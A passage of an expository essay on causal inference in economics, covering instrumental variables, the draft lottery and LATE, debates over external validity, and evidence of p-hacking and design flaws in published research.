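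This is evidence against a very large deterrent effect but not against a modest one, because, as Angrist and Pischke add, only a large effect would be visible against the normal yearly fluctuations. In the early 2000s the United States had about 16,000 murders and 60 executions a year. If each execution prevented five murders, the annual total would be 300 lower, a reduction of less than 2%. The murder rate often changed by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

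Donohue and Wolfers also re-examined several newer studies that used state-level data, including one that estimated that each execution prevented 18 murders. They found that small changes in the sample, the control variables or the instruments could eliminate these effects or reverse their sign. They concluded that states execute too few people for anyone to reliably separate the effect of executions from other influences on the murder rate.

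Leamer showed that the estimates from one data set were fragile, which left open the possibility that a better regression or a longer series would settle the question. Donohue and Wolfers argued that a convincing study would need large changes in the use of executions that were unrelated to other causes of murder. The United States has had very few such changes, so more years of similar data would not help much.

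In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed more than three decades of research in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*. It concluded that the studies do not tell us whether capital punishment reduces murder, increases it or has no effect, and that policymakers should not use them to decide the question. Besides the small number of executions, the committee objected that most studies ignored the other punishments murderers face, such as long prison sentences, which also differ between states. The studies also had to assume, with almost no evidence, how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. Only about 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, often after many years, so it's not obvious what risk a potential murderer would have in mind.

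The committee recommended collecting data on those perceptions and on non-capital sentences. In 1978, three years after Ehrlich's paper, an earlier panel of the same council had also found no useful evidence on the death penalty.

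## Instrumental variables and the limits of a local answer

Many natural experiments only change the chance that someone gets a treatment. To account for this in the Israeli schools, Angrist and Lavy divided the jump in test scores by the drop in class size. The same division works for any instrument, the economists' term for an outside factor that moves some people into a treatment. A good instrument removes confounding much as a randomized trial does, but the estimate describes only the people whose treatment the instrument changed, and economists disagree about how useful such an estimate is.

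### An instrument and its assumptions

Suppose an agricultural office wants to know what fertilizer does for yields in its county. It can't make farms use fertilizer, but it can draw half of them by lot and post each a coupon for a free supply. Some farms ignore the coupon, and some farms without one buy fertilizer anyway. A comparison of users with non-users would suffer from confounding, because farmers decide for themselves whether to use it. The office can instead use the coupon as an instrument, under four assumptions:

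| Assumption | What it means here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Coupons change how many farms use fertilizer | Nearly every farm throws the coupon away |
| As-good-as-random assignment | The farms with coupons are otherwise like the farms without | The office posts coupons to farmers it likes |
| Exclusion | Coupons affect yields only through fertilizer | The envelope also contains advice on planting |
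| Monotonicity | No farm uses fertilizer only when it gets no coupon | Some farmers distrust anything the office gives away, and stop using it |

The office can check relevance by counting users, and it can partly check the assignment by comparing the farms' earlier yields. It mostly has to argue for exclusion and monotonicity, because nobody sees what a farm would have done if the draw had gone the other way.

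Assume for now that fertilizer adds the same amount, b, to every farm's yield. Then

average yield with coupons = baseline + b × share using fertilizer with coupons

average yield without coupons = baseline + b × share using fertilizer without coupons.

Random assignment and exclusion make the baseline the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

b = difference in average yield / difference in share using fertilizer.

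Econometricians call this ratio the Wald estimator. If the farms with coupons produce 6 kg more per plot on average, and coupons raise fertilizer use from 20% to 50% of farms, b is 6 / 0.3, or 20 kg per plot. Relevance matters because without it the denominator is zero.

### The Vietnam draft lottery

*Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (Angrist, 1990) used this method to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. A simple comparison of veterans with other men is unreliable. Men with poor civilian prospects had more reason to enlist, but the armed forces rejected men who failed a medical examination or an aptitude test, so the bias could go either way.

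From 1970, the US government set the order of the draft by lottery. A televised drawing gave every birthday a number from 1 to 365, and the Defense Department called men in that order up to a ceiling, which was 195 for men born in 1950. Men whose numbers were at or below the ceiling were draft-eligible. Many of them never served, often because they failed the examination, and some men with high numbers volunteered. Among white men born in 1950, about 35.3% of those eligible and 19.3% of those not eligible served, a difference of 15.9 percentage points before rounding.

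In 1981, the eligible men earned $435.80 less on average than the others. The Wald estimate of the effect of service on annual earnings is therefore

−435.8 / 0.159 = −$2,741.

(Angrist's own table gives −$2,196 for these men. He first corrected for a cap on the earnings that Social Security recorded, and then converted the result to 1978 dollars.)

The earnings difference has a standard error of $210.50, and dividing that by 0.159 gives a standard error of $1,324 for the Wald estimate. The 95% interval runs from about −$5,400 to −$100. Angrist's formula treats the 0.159 as exact, but it comes from a survey with only 351 men in this group and has a standard error of 0.04. Allowing for that raises the standard error of the Wald estimate to about $1,490. Any single estimate is therefore rather imprecise. When Angrist combined four cohorts and four years of earnings, and used finer groups of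 lottery numbers, he estimated a loss of $1,920 in 1978 dollars, with a standard error of $576. He put the loss to white veterans at about 15% of annual earnings. For nonwhite men, the lottery had less effect on who served, and the combined estimate of −$1,000 had a standard error of $2,600.

Earlier earnings support the claim that the lottery was as good as random. In 1969, before the draft reached them, draft-eligible white men born in 1950 earned $2 less than ineligible ones, with a standard error of $35. In 1970 the gap was $234. Men born in 1953 provide another check, because they got lottery numbers but the government drafted none of them. If low numbers reduced earnings for reasons unrelated to the draft, these men should show a loss too. In 1981, those with low numbers earned $34 more than those with high numbers, although the standard error of $199 leaves room for a moderate loss.

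Exclusion is harder to defend. A man with a low number could have stayed in college to get a deferment, which might have raised his later earnings. Heckman suggested in 1997 that employers might have given less training to men they expected to lose to the draft, which would have lowered those men's earnings. Dividing by 0.159 magnifies any such effect about six times. If low numbers raised average earnings by $50 through extra college, the estimated effect of service would be off by about $315. The men born in 1953 can't settle this, because the draft soon ended and employers no longer had a reason to treat those with low numbers differently.

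### When the instrument is weak

The magnification is worse when the instrument barely changes the treatment. In *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, Angrist and Krueger (1991) estimated how much an extra year of school adds to a man's wage, using his quarter of birth as an instrument. School laws typically required children to start first grade in the autumn of the calendar year they turned six, and to stay until they turned 16. A boy born in January would start at about six years and eight months and could leave in the middle of tenth grade. A boy born in December would start before his sixth birthday and finish tenth grade before he could leave.

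Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had about 0.11 years less schooling than the rest and earned about 1.1% less. Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap implies that a year of school raises earnings by about 10%, compared with about 7% in an ordinary regression. Angrist and Krueger thought their instrumental-variable estimates were close enough to the ordinary regression estimates to suggest that the latter had little bias.

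Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, accepted that the school laws had this effect but doubted that this was the only reason quarter of birth and earnings were related. Suppose boys born in winter came from slightly poorer families, and this explained 0.5 of the 1.1 percentage points. The true return to a year of school would then be 0.6 / 0.11, or about 5.5%, instead of 10%. Quarter of birth explained no more than 0.02% of the variation in schooling, which means the correlation between the two was about 0.01. With a correlation that weak, the instrumental variables estimate is as biased as an ordinary regression even if the instrument's correlation with the omitted influences on wages is only a hundredth of schooling's. A larger sample does not reduce this bias.

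Bound and colleagues also identified a problem that arises even when exclusion holds. With several instruments, researchers use two-stage least squares. They first regress the treatment on the instruments to predict each person's treatment, then regress the outcome on that prediction. If the instruments have no connection with schooling, the first regression still fits some of the noise in the sample. The predictions then contain a random part of the men's actual schooling, along with any ability or family advantage that went with it, so the second regression has the same bias as an ordinary regression on schooling. The first regression can overfit more when there are more instruments. Some of Angrist and Krueger's regressions had as many as 180, because they let the effect of birth quarter differ by year and state of birth.

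Bound and colleagues showed how serious this could be by replacing the men's real quarters of birth with randomly generated ones. The random quarters could have no connection with schooling or wages, yet they produced estimates and standard errors much like the published ones. A reader who saw only the coefficient and standard error would not have known anything was wrong.

Weak instruments also pull the estimate towards the ordinary regression, so the closeness of the two is poor evidence that the ordinary regression was unbiased. The simple comparison of first-quarter births with all others is less open to this objection, because a single instrument leaves little room for overfitting. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, from a course that Angrist helped teach, the 1991 conclusions hold when researchers allow for differences between mothers who give birth at different times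 of year. The original result may therefore be about right, but the regressions with many instruments support it less than they seemed to.

Bound and colleagues recommended that researchers always report the F-statistic from the first regression, which measures how well the instruments predict the treatment compared with chance. With a single instrument, F is the square of the instrument's t-value. The bias from overfitting is roughly 1/F of the bias in an ordinary regression, so an F of 2 leaves about half of that bias and an F of 20 leaves about a twentieth. In military records for white men born in 1951, draft eligibility raised the share who served by 0.136 with a standard error of 0.006, so F is more than 500.

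Many economists came to treat an F above 10 as safe. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) argues that this threshold is often too low, and that studies of schooling and earnings need an F of at least 50. It also recommends the Anderson–Rubin test over the usual t-test, even when the instrument is strong. To test a proposed effect, the analyst subtracts it from the outcome of everyone who got the treatment and checks whether what remains is related to the instrument. Testing for an effect of zero therefore doesn't require dividing by the instrument's effect on treatment. For the white men born in 1950, the analyst just checks whether the eligible men earned less in 1981. The t-value for that difference is −435.8 / 210.5, or about −2.1.

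### Whose effect the ratio measures

All this assumed that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. In 1994, Guido Imbens and Angrist worked out what the Wald ratio measures when it doesn't. They divided the population by how people respond to the instrument. In the coupon example, compliers use fertilizer only if they get a coupon. Always-takers use it either way, never-takers don't use it in either case, and defiers use it only if they don't get a coupon.

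Write Z = 1 if a farm gets a coupon and Z = 0 if it doesn't. D(1) and D(0) are 1 or 0 according to whether the farm would use fertilizer in each case, and Y(1) and Y(0) are its potential yields with and without fertilizer. Their theorem states that under the four assumptions in the table,

[(average Y when Z = 1) − (average Y when Z = 0)] / [(average D when Z = 1) − (average D when Z = 0)] = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among farms with D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0.

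The right-hand side is the average effect among compliers, which Imbens and Angrist called the local average treatment effect. A coupon doesn't change what always-takers or never-takers do, so by exclusion it doesn't change their yields, and they add nothing to the difference in the numerator. Monotonicity rules out defiers. The numerator is therefore the compliers' share of the population times their average effect, and the denominator is their share.

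Without monotonicity, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose 30% of farms are compliers who gain 10 kg from fertilizer and 10% are defiers who gain 40 kg. The numerator is 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = −1 and the denominator is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The office estimates an effect of −5 kg, even though fertilizer helps every farm whose behaviour the coupon changed.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the local effect may differ from the average effect in the whole population, and can have the opposite sign. The earlier estimate of 20 kg could have come from this invented county:

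| Group | Share of farms | Yield without fertilizer (kg) | Yield with fertilizer (kg) | Effect (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers (poor soil) | 30% | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| Always-takers (average soil) | 20% | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| Never-takers (rich soil) | 50% | 110 | 90 | −20 |

With coupons, the average yield is 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 110 = 102 kg. Without them it is 96 kg, because the compliers produce 70 kg instead of 90. The coupon raises the average yield by 6 kg and changes fertilizer use on 30% of farms, so the estimated effect is 6 / 0.3 = +20 kg. But if every farm in the county used fertilizer, the average yield would be 2 kg lower than if none did (0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −2). In a large sample the standard error would be tiny, and the office could not tell from the regression output that making fertilizer compulsory would lower the average yield.

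The draft lottery divided men into the same groups. If there were no defiers, the 19.3% of ineligible white men who served were always-takers, the 64.7% of eligible men who did not serve were never-takers, and the remaining 15.9% of the cohort were compliers. Fewer than a third of the cohort's veterans were compliers, and the rest would have served whatever their number. The estimated loss of $2,741 applies to men who served because of the draft. Angrist thought volunteers were probably less likely than draftees to suffer a career disadvantage. The lottery cannot test this, because it did not change whether volunteers served.

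Researchers can't tell which individuals are compliers either. An eligible man who served may have been a complier or an always-taker, and his record looks the same in both cases.

### Does the local effect answer the question?

In 2009, Angus Deaton's *Instruments of Development* and James Heckman and Sergio Urzua's *Comparing IV with Structural Models* objected that economists were giving these estimates too much importance. Their case can be put as four claims:

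1. A treatment affects different people differently.
2. A valid instrument therefore gives the average effect among its own compliers, and another valid instrument may give a different answer.
3. The effect on those compliers is often not what anyone wanted to know.
4. Researchers should start from a question and make the assumptions about behaviour needed to answer it.

The first two claims follow from the theorem or are part of its setting, so both sides accept them. Suppose the agricultural office sends advisers to a random half of farms, and their advice persuades only the rich-soil farms to use fertilizer. The Wald estimate is −20 kg using the visits as the instrument and +20 kg using the coupons. Both instruments are valid, and the choice between them determines which effect the office estimates. Econometricians used to treat such a conflict as a sign that one of the instruments was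 invalid.

Deaton illustrated the problem with railways in China. An economist who wants to know whether building railway stations reduces poverty needs an instrument. It could be a government decision to favour certain areas for new infrastructure, or an earthquake that happened to destroy some stations. Each instrument identifies the average effect of the stations it added or removed, and Deaton saw no general reason why the Chinese government or the World Bank should care about that average.

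Heckman and Urzua added that even the compliers' average can be hard to interpret when people have more than two options. For example, a scholarship might lead 100 people to choose university, 60 of whom would otherwise have taken a job and 40 gone to a vocational college. If university raises annual earnings by $5,000 compared with the job and lowers them by $2,500 compared with the vocational college, the instrumental-variable estimate is (60 × 5,000 − 40 × 2,500) / 100 = $2,000, which is not the effect on any of the 100 people. The estimate also depends on the mix of alternatives, so it would change if the vocational college closed.

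Imbens replied in "Better LATE Than Nothing" (LATE stands for local average treatment effect). He conceded that compliers are often not the group a researcher would have chosen to study, but they are the only group for which the data contain direct evidence of the treatment's effect. In the coupon experiment, the office never sees a rich-soil farm using fertilizer, so any claim about fertilizer's effect on such farms has to rest on an assumption. Imbens thought researchers should report the local effect, which the data can show, and present any extrapolation to other people separately so that readers can judge it.

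Bounds on the population effect can show how much the extrapolation matters. Suppose the office knows only that yields in the county always fall between 60 and 130 kg, with or without fertilizer. Never-takers produce 110 kg without it, so the effect on them could be from −50 to +20 kg. Always-takers produce 100 kg with it, so the effect on them could be from −30 to +40 kg. Combined with the compliers' effect of +20 kg, these ranges put the average effect for the whole county between −25 and +24 kg. Even though the experiment is sound, it doesn't reveal whether that average is positive or negative. Narrowing the range requires more information about the other 70% of farms.

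Whether the local effect is the wrong quantity depends on the decision. If the office is deciding whether to post coupons to more farms like these, the effect on compliers is almost exactly what it needs, and the county average of −2 would mislead it. If it is considering a rule that every farm must use fertilizer, it needs the county average, and the effect on compliers would mislead it. Similarly, the draft-lottery estimate is more useful to a government deciding how to compensate conscripts than to one setting pay for an all-volunteer army. Deaton and Heckman were right that a valid instrument does not guarantee a useful answer, but their third claim is too strong as a general rule.

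Imbens's side has the better case on internal validity, meaning whether an estimate is right for the people and setting in the study. An estimate for the wrong group can still be correct for that group, whereas severe confounding may make an estimate wrong for every group, even if the study covers the right one.

### Extrapolation and the case for models

The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* invited replies when it published Angrist and Pischke's essay in 2010. Several concerned external validity, which is whether a result holds for other people, places or times.

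Leamer (2010), in *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia*, praised the case for experiments but argued that it promised too much. Asymptopia is his name for the place where samples are infinitely large and every estimate has converged on the truth. Economists never get there, like Tantalus reaching for fruit, but they use theorems that hold only there. For example, two-stage least squares converges on the truth as the sample grows if the instruments are valid and relevant, but if they are weak, it can still be seriously biased in a sample of hundreds of thousands. Leamer also criticized the routine use of "robust" standard errors, which allow for uneven noise in the data. They change the width of the confidence interval but don't correct a wrong estimate.

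Leamer's main concern about experiments was that the size of an effect can depend on conditions. Randomization balances other influences on yield between treated and untreated plots, but it doesn't make the effect of fertilizer the same everywhere. Suppose fertilizer adds 30 kg in a wet year and 10 kg in a dry one. A trial over three wet years and one dry year gives an average of 25 kg, which is far too high for a dry decade, however many plots the trial has. This is another form of misspecification uncertainty, about where the result applies. He wanted researchers to vary their assumptions about extrapolation, as he had wanted them to vary their control variables.

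Leamer offered the financial crisis as a warning. He, the rating agencies and investors had all concluded from past recessions that house prices would fall only a little in the next one. They had plenty of data, but none from a period with conditions like those of 2008.

Angrist and Pischke had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that Tennessee's experiment with classes of 15 and 25 might not show what happens when classes shrink from 40 to 30, and that the results might be peculiar to Tennessee. They answered that all evidence on causal effects is local, because it comes from a particular time, place and research design, and that a more general model doesn't make the underlying data more representative. Researchers make results more general by accumulating studies in different settings.

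Military service is one of their examples. Angrist had estimated its effects for veterans of the Second World War, Vietnam, the first Gulf War and the years between, and generally found that it reduced the civilian earnings of white men. But the effect changes over a lifetime. In *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-era Conscription*, Angrist and Chen used the same lotteries with data from the 2000 census and found losses close to zero. They explained that experience raises earnings quickly for young workers and slowly in middle age, so the years lost to the army matter less as time passes. Veterans had also gained some extra schooling, apparently because the government paid for it under the GI Bill.

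Accumulation worked here, but it took some economic theory to make sense of the results. Averaging the estimates for the 1980s with the estimate for 2000 would have produced a number that was wrong for both periods. Accumulation also fails if all the studies have similar compliers. A hundred studies that use school-leaving laws as an instrument would mostly measure the value of extra high school for people who wanted to drop out. Combining them would reveal little about what a degree is worth to a typical graduate, just as combining results from ten farms that put fertilizer on their sunny plots wouldn't remove the bias from sunlight.

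Michael Keane, in "A Structural Perspective on the Experimentalist School", argued that economists need explicit models for this reason. A structural model describes the choices people have, what they know and what they want. The researcher estimates its parameters, such as how much leisure a person would give up for extra pay, and then simulates a policy by changing the options in the model. Robert Lucas had made this approach popular with his 1976 argument that people change their behaviour when the government changes its rules. A relationship that held under the old rules may therefore break down under new ones, while preferences and technology should be more stable.

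Keane also argued that natural experiments depend on assumptions about behaviour. The draft-lottery study, for example, depends on the assumption that neither employers nor students reacted to lottery numbers in ways that affected earnings. Someone building a structural model would have to state how both groups behaved. The assumptions would then be easier to find, but they could still be false, and a typical structural model has many more of them.

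Models are hardest to avoid when a decision must be made before anyone has experience of its consequences. Angrist and Pischke conceded that competition authorities must judge a merger before it happens, while a design-based study can only measure its effects afterwards. But they argued that the authorities should want evidence that merger simulations predict well, and the comparisons they cited for airlines, cereals and motor oil were discouraging.

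Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had published a more encouraging comparison in 2006. They studied Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers if their children attended school and that the government first introduced in randomly chosen villages. They built a structural model of how families decide about school and having children, and estimated it without any data on families who had received the payments. The model predicted effects close to those found in the trial. They then used it to simulate other payment schedules, and found one that should increase schooling more at a similar cost. The trial could not have shown this, because no village had that schedule, but it gave readers most of their reason to believe the simulation. Using an experiment to test a model and the model to extrapolate seems better than relying on either alone, though accurate predictions near the tested policy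 don't guarantee accuracy far from it.

### Economies without a control group

In his reply, "But Economics Is Not an Experimental Science", Sims accepted that natural experiments can be useful but denied that they could free economists from the usual difficulties of inference. In macroeconomics especially, the same history is open to several interpretations, and he thought the realistic aim was to use data to narrow the range of disagreement.

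Angrist and Pischke thought macroeconomists could do more to find good comparisons. They admired the work of Christina and David Romer, who read the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings to find occasions when the bank tightened monetary policy in a way that resembled an experiment. Output fell substantially after these episodes, and the effects lasted. But in 1997, Eric Leeper showed that earlier economic data could help predict the Romers' dates. This would suggest that the bank was partly responding to the state of the economy, so the fall in output may have had other causes. The Romers later published a version that took the bank's forecasts into account, and Angrist and Pischke report that the findings were similar.

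That is an improvement on listing variables as exogenous by default, as the builders of the large models did, but it is still far from random assignment by lottery. A researcher who studies monetary policy has one national economy, few episodes and a central bank whose job is to react to events. Sims's caution therefore seems justified for monetary policy, even if it is less persuasive for class sizes or job training.

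### Questions that have no good instrument

A different complaint was that researchers had begun to choose questions because a good natural experiment was available. In 2007 the journalist Noam Scheiber accused young economists of neglecting poverty and unemployment to study television game shows. He quoted the economist Raj Chetty, who said people were thinking more about the method than the question.

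Angrist and Pischke answered that a narrow setting can still provide evidence on a broad question. In one experiment, researchers temporarily raised the commission of randomly chosen bicycle messengers in Zurich. The messengers shifted their work into the weeks with higher pay, and the researchers estimated how strongly workers respond to temporary wage changes, a parameter that many macroeconomic models require. Bicycle messengers are an unusual group, but Angrist and Pischke pointed out that workers in heavy manufacturing, whom labour economists had studied for decades, are not typical either.

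They also listed studies of much larger questions. In 2001, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson asked whether good political institutions make countries richer. Rich countries can more easily afford good institutions, so a correlation between the two could reflect reverse causality. To address this, they used the death rates of early European settlers as an instrument. Europeans set up colonies to extract resources where settlers tended to die of disease, and more often built institutions like those at home, with stronger property rights, where settlers survived. Many of these institutions lasted.

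For this to work, the diseases that killed settlers must affect incomes today only through institutions. But malaria could also reduce incomes directly by making people ill, and settlers may have brought skills as well as laws. David Albouy also questioned the mortality data. The exclusion assumption here has to hold over several centuries of history, compared with about ten years of men's lives in the draft lottery study. Large questions tend to require such assumptions because many things change over the relevant period.

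Angrist and Pischke favoured giving well-designed studies the most weight and treating other evidence as provisional, and they accepted that knowledge might then grow slowly. This is a reasonable way to weigh evidence but a poor way to decide what to study. If journals reward the cleanest design, researchers will learn most about treatments that some lottery or cutoff happened to assign. Governments must still make decisions about monetary policy and the death penalty, and they will have to rely on weaker evidence or models to do so.

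## Whether better designs ended the specification search

A researcher with a good source of variation still has to choose a sample, an outcome measure, control variables and a way of computing standard errors, and can do so after seeing the results. Angrist and Pischke supported their thesis mostly with examples of good studies, which left open the possibility that economists had adopted the new designs but kept searching across specifications. Since 2010, other researchers have counted how many papers use the designs and checked the published results for signs of searching and other errors.

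### How far the designs spread

In *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) searched about 44,000 papers for the names of methods. About 31,500 were NBER working papers, and the rest came from eleven leading journals in economics and finance. In 2024, 63% of papers in applied microeconomics mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method, compared with 47% in finance and 39% in macroeconomics and other fields. Finance and macroeconomics are now about where applied microeconomics was in 2008–2010. Most of the growth in their shares comes from difference-in-differences. Without it, the share would be about 30% in finance and 48% in applied microeconomics. A keyword search also picks up papers that mention a method without using it, so actual use is probably lower.

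Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2025), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, looked beyond the elite journals and used the language model GPT-4o to classify 91,632 political science articles from 2003 to 2023. Among quantitative studies that try to explain something, the share with an explicit research design rose from 15% to 40%. The share that relied on a statistical model with no separate identification strategy fell from 57% to 39%, and another 18% in 2023 used other methods, such as simple correlations. Over the whole period, 71% of the model-based studies were plain regressions, often with many control variables, much like the regressions Leamer complained about.

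Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what they show or ask respondents, made up 44% of the design-based studies in 2023. Without them, the design-based share rose only from about 11% to about 22%. That is still a large increase, but many political questions can't be studied with a questionnaire. These shares are approximate, because the language model's classification of a paper's research design matched the human coders' only 73% of the time.

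Counting designs reveals little about their quality, because the model relied on each paper's description of its own method. Experts also find it harder to judge a design's quality than to identify the design. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to read the same 24 papers independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the specialists' agreement was 0.93 on which design a paper used and 0.75 on how well it was applied. For instrumental variables and difference-in-differences, agreement on quality was just under 0.7, but there were only two papers for each design.

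### Results that just pass the threshold

If nobody selected results for significance, roughly as many t-values would fall just below 1.96 as just above it. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, in *Methods Matter* (2020), used this to look for p-hacking and publication bias. They collected 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles that 25 leading economics journals published in 2015 and 2018, keeping only the main results of each article. The first column of figures below covers t-values between 1.76 and 2.16. The second is an estimate of how strongly the publication process favours significant results.

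| Design | Tests just above 1.96 per 100 just below | How many times likelier a significant result is to be published |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 125 | 4.2 |
| Instrumental variables | 118 | 4.7 |
| Regression discontinuity | 103 | 2.8 |
| Randomized trial | fewer than 100 | 1.9 |

The differences might come from the people or fields that favour each design, so Brodeur and colleagues controlled for authors' experience and institutions, and then for field or journal. In a somewhat wider window, instrumental-variable results were still 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to be significant than results from randomized trials. The gap for difference-in-differences fell to about 5 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

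Rounding explains some of the bunching. If a table gives a coefficient of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the t-value calculated from them is exactly 2, although the unrounded numbers could give anything from 1 to 5. Tables with few decimal places therefore produce too many t-values of 2, just above the 5% significance threshold of 1.96. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on *Methods Matter*, corrected for this. The evidence of p-hacking at that threshold then disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables.

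Researchers who use instruments have a second threshold to pass, a first-stage F-statistic of 10. Brodeur and colleagues found 2,175 of these statistics. The most common values were just above 10, and only 12% were below it. Studies with weaker instruments also had more t-values bunched around 1.96. There was much less bunching when the instrument was random assignment in a trial where some participants didn't comply. The formula is the same, but in a trial the researcher can't choose an instrument after looking at the data.

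For 279 of the articles, the team could compare the published version with a working paper from before submission. The two sets of t-values had almost the same distribution, so revising a paper for a journal apparently neither caused nor removed the bunching. This comparison cannot show whether editors prefer papers with significant results. The team also found no improvement between 2005–2011 and 2018. Economics still did better than political science and sociology. In the same narrow window, it had 1.1 significant results for every insignificant one, while older samples from those two fields had more than two.

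A bunching test only detects people who stop searching once their t-value reaches 1.96. It misses a researcher who keeps searching until the t-value is 4, and it also misses the farmer who leaves out sunlight and gets a t-value of 7.5 on the first try.

### Instrumental variables on re-examination

Young (2022), in *Consistency without inference*, re-examined 1,309 instrumental-variable regressions from 30 papers in American Economic Association journals. He ran simulations based on the regressions and recalculated their results after dropping observations or resampling the data. Many regressions depended heavily on a few observations and had errors that were correlated or had unequal variance. These conditions make the usual tests unreliable, and checking the F-statistic does little to identify the affected regressions. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier draft, with a slightly larger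 sample, in which more than half of the significant results depended on one or two observations or clusters.

Young also found that the instrumental-variable estimates often differed greatly from those of ordinary regressions, but were so imprecise that they could rarely rule out the ordinary estimates. A researcher who switches to an instrument because they suspect the ordinary regression is biased may therefore get an estimate too imprecise to show whether it was.

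In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues replicated more than 60 studies and found similar problems with instrument strength and standard errors. They also found that the instrumental-variable estimate was usually larger than the ordinary least squares estimate. The gap was wider for weaker instruments in observational studies but not in experiments.

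A failure of exclusion would produce this pattern, since a weak instrument magnifies any direct effect it has on the outcome. Selection for significance could also produce it, because weak instruments have large standard errors, so only very large estimates pass the test and get published. The two explanations could both be true, and either is a reason to doubt the published estimates.

### When treatment starts at different dates

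States often pass the same law in different years. For a long time economists analysed such cases with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives every state and every year its own intercept and estimates a single coefficient for the treatment. Most readers took that coefficient to be an average effect. Around 2020, econometricians including Clément de Chaisemartin, Xavier D'Haultfœuille and Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that it can be badly misleading. Goodman-Bacon proved that the coefficient is a weighted average of all the simple difference-in-differences comparisons between pairs of groups, and that some of these comparisons use an already-treated group as the control.

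In an invented example, plots in two equally large counties would yield 80 kg every year without lime. Lime adds 2 kg in its first year and 10 kg in its second, as it works into the soil. The East starts using it in 2002 and the West in 2003.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East (kg per plot) | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| West (kg per plot) | 80 | 80 | 82 |

From 2001 to 2002 the East gains 2 kg and the West, still without lime, gains nothing. That comparison correctly gives +2. From 2002 to 2003 the West starts using lime and gains 2 kg, but the East gains 8 kg because its lime is becoming more effective. That comparison gives 2 − 8 = −6. In this small example the regression gives both comparisons equal weight, so the coefficient is

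(2 − 6) / 2 = −2.

Lime raised yields in every county and year in which it was used, by 4.7 kg on average, yet the regression estimate is a reduction of 2 kg. The two counties would have followed exactly parallel trends without lime, so the assumption behind the design holds.

If lime added 2 kg in every year, both comparisons and the regression would give +2. The mistake comes from the hidden assumption that an effect stays the same as time passes after the treatment starts. Design-based researchers thought they had mostly stopped needing assumptions like this about the outcome. A careful analyst of that period would have calculated the −2 first, without any specification search.

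Econometricians soon proposed estimators that avoid using treated groups as comparisons. In "Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends" (2025), Albert Chiu and colleagues applied six of them to 49 published studies in political science. The new estimates mostly had the same sign as the originals, so reversals as extreme as the lime example seem to be rare. But the estimates varied a lot between methods, and many studies had too little data to detect an effect once the analysis allowed it to vary.

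### The cost of passing a pre-trend test

In "Pretest with Caution" (2022), Jonathan Roth pointed out that tests for parallel trends before a policy often miss differences in trend large enough to matter, and that keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias in those studies worse.

Suppose a policy has no effect, but the treated group's outcome was already rising by 2 units a year relative to the comparison group's. Each estimate of this yearly change has a standard error of 1. The researcher checks the estimate for the year before the policy and goes ahead if it is below 1.96, and so not statistically significant. The expected estimate is 2, so about 48% of such studies pass.

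If every study went ahead, the average estimated effect would be 2, all of it bias. Among those that pass, it is about 2.4. The two yearly changes share a measurement, the gap between the groups just before the policy. A study is likelier to pass if chance made that gap too small, because the outcome then seems to have risen little beforehand. The same error makes the rise after the policy look too big. (This assumes independent errors of equal size in each year. In other cases the screening can reduce the bias instead.)

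Roth ran simulations based on twelve published studies and found that the usual tests would often miss trends that could produce a bias about as large as the estimated effect. A flat line before the policy is still better than a sloping one, but it is weaker evidence than readers tend to assume. A researcher who tries several comparison groups and keeps the one with the flattest line is running a specification search, even without looking at the policy's effect.

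### How many significant results are false

Lang (2023), in *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, asked what share of significant results come from treatments that have no effect. Suppose economists test 100 treatments at the 5% significance level, half of the treatments work, and each test has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect. They will get about 30 correct significant results and 2.5 false ones, so about 8% of the significant results are false, not 5%. The share is higher if fewer treatments work or the tests are less powerful.

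Nobody knows what share of treatments work, so Lang estimated it from the distribution of published t-values. He used 2,082 significant results with t-values below 10 from 663 articles, most of which used the new designs. When a treatment does nothing, only about one in twenty of the t-values above 1.96 is also above 3. When it works, the t-values are more spread out. A steep drop in the number of t-values just above 1.96 therefore suggests that many of the results are due to chance.

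His first model, which assumes that the published standard errors are right, implies that about 10% of the significant results are false, and so are 31% of those with a t-value of exactly 1.96. In his preferred model those figures are 41% and 65%, and a result needs a t-value of 5.48 before the chance that it is false falls to 5%.

The gap between the two models comes mostly from the preferred model allowing published t-values to be too large by a constant factor, which it estimates at 1.64. A published t-value of 1.96 is then really about 1.2, which an ineffective treatment would reach by chance 23% of the time instead of 5%. In the example with 100 treatments, the 50 that do nothing would produce almost 12 false results instead of 2.5, and the false share would rise from 8% to 28%. The preferred model also estimates that only 39% of treatments work, rather than the example's 50%, which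 raises the false share to about 38%, close to Lang's own figure.

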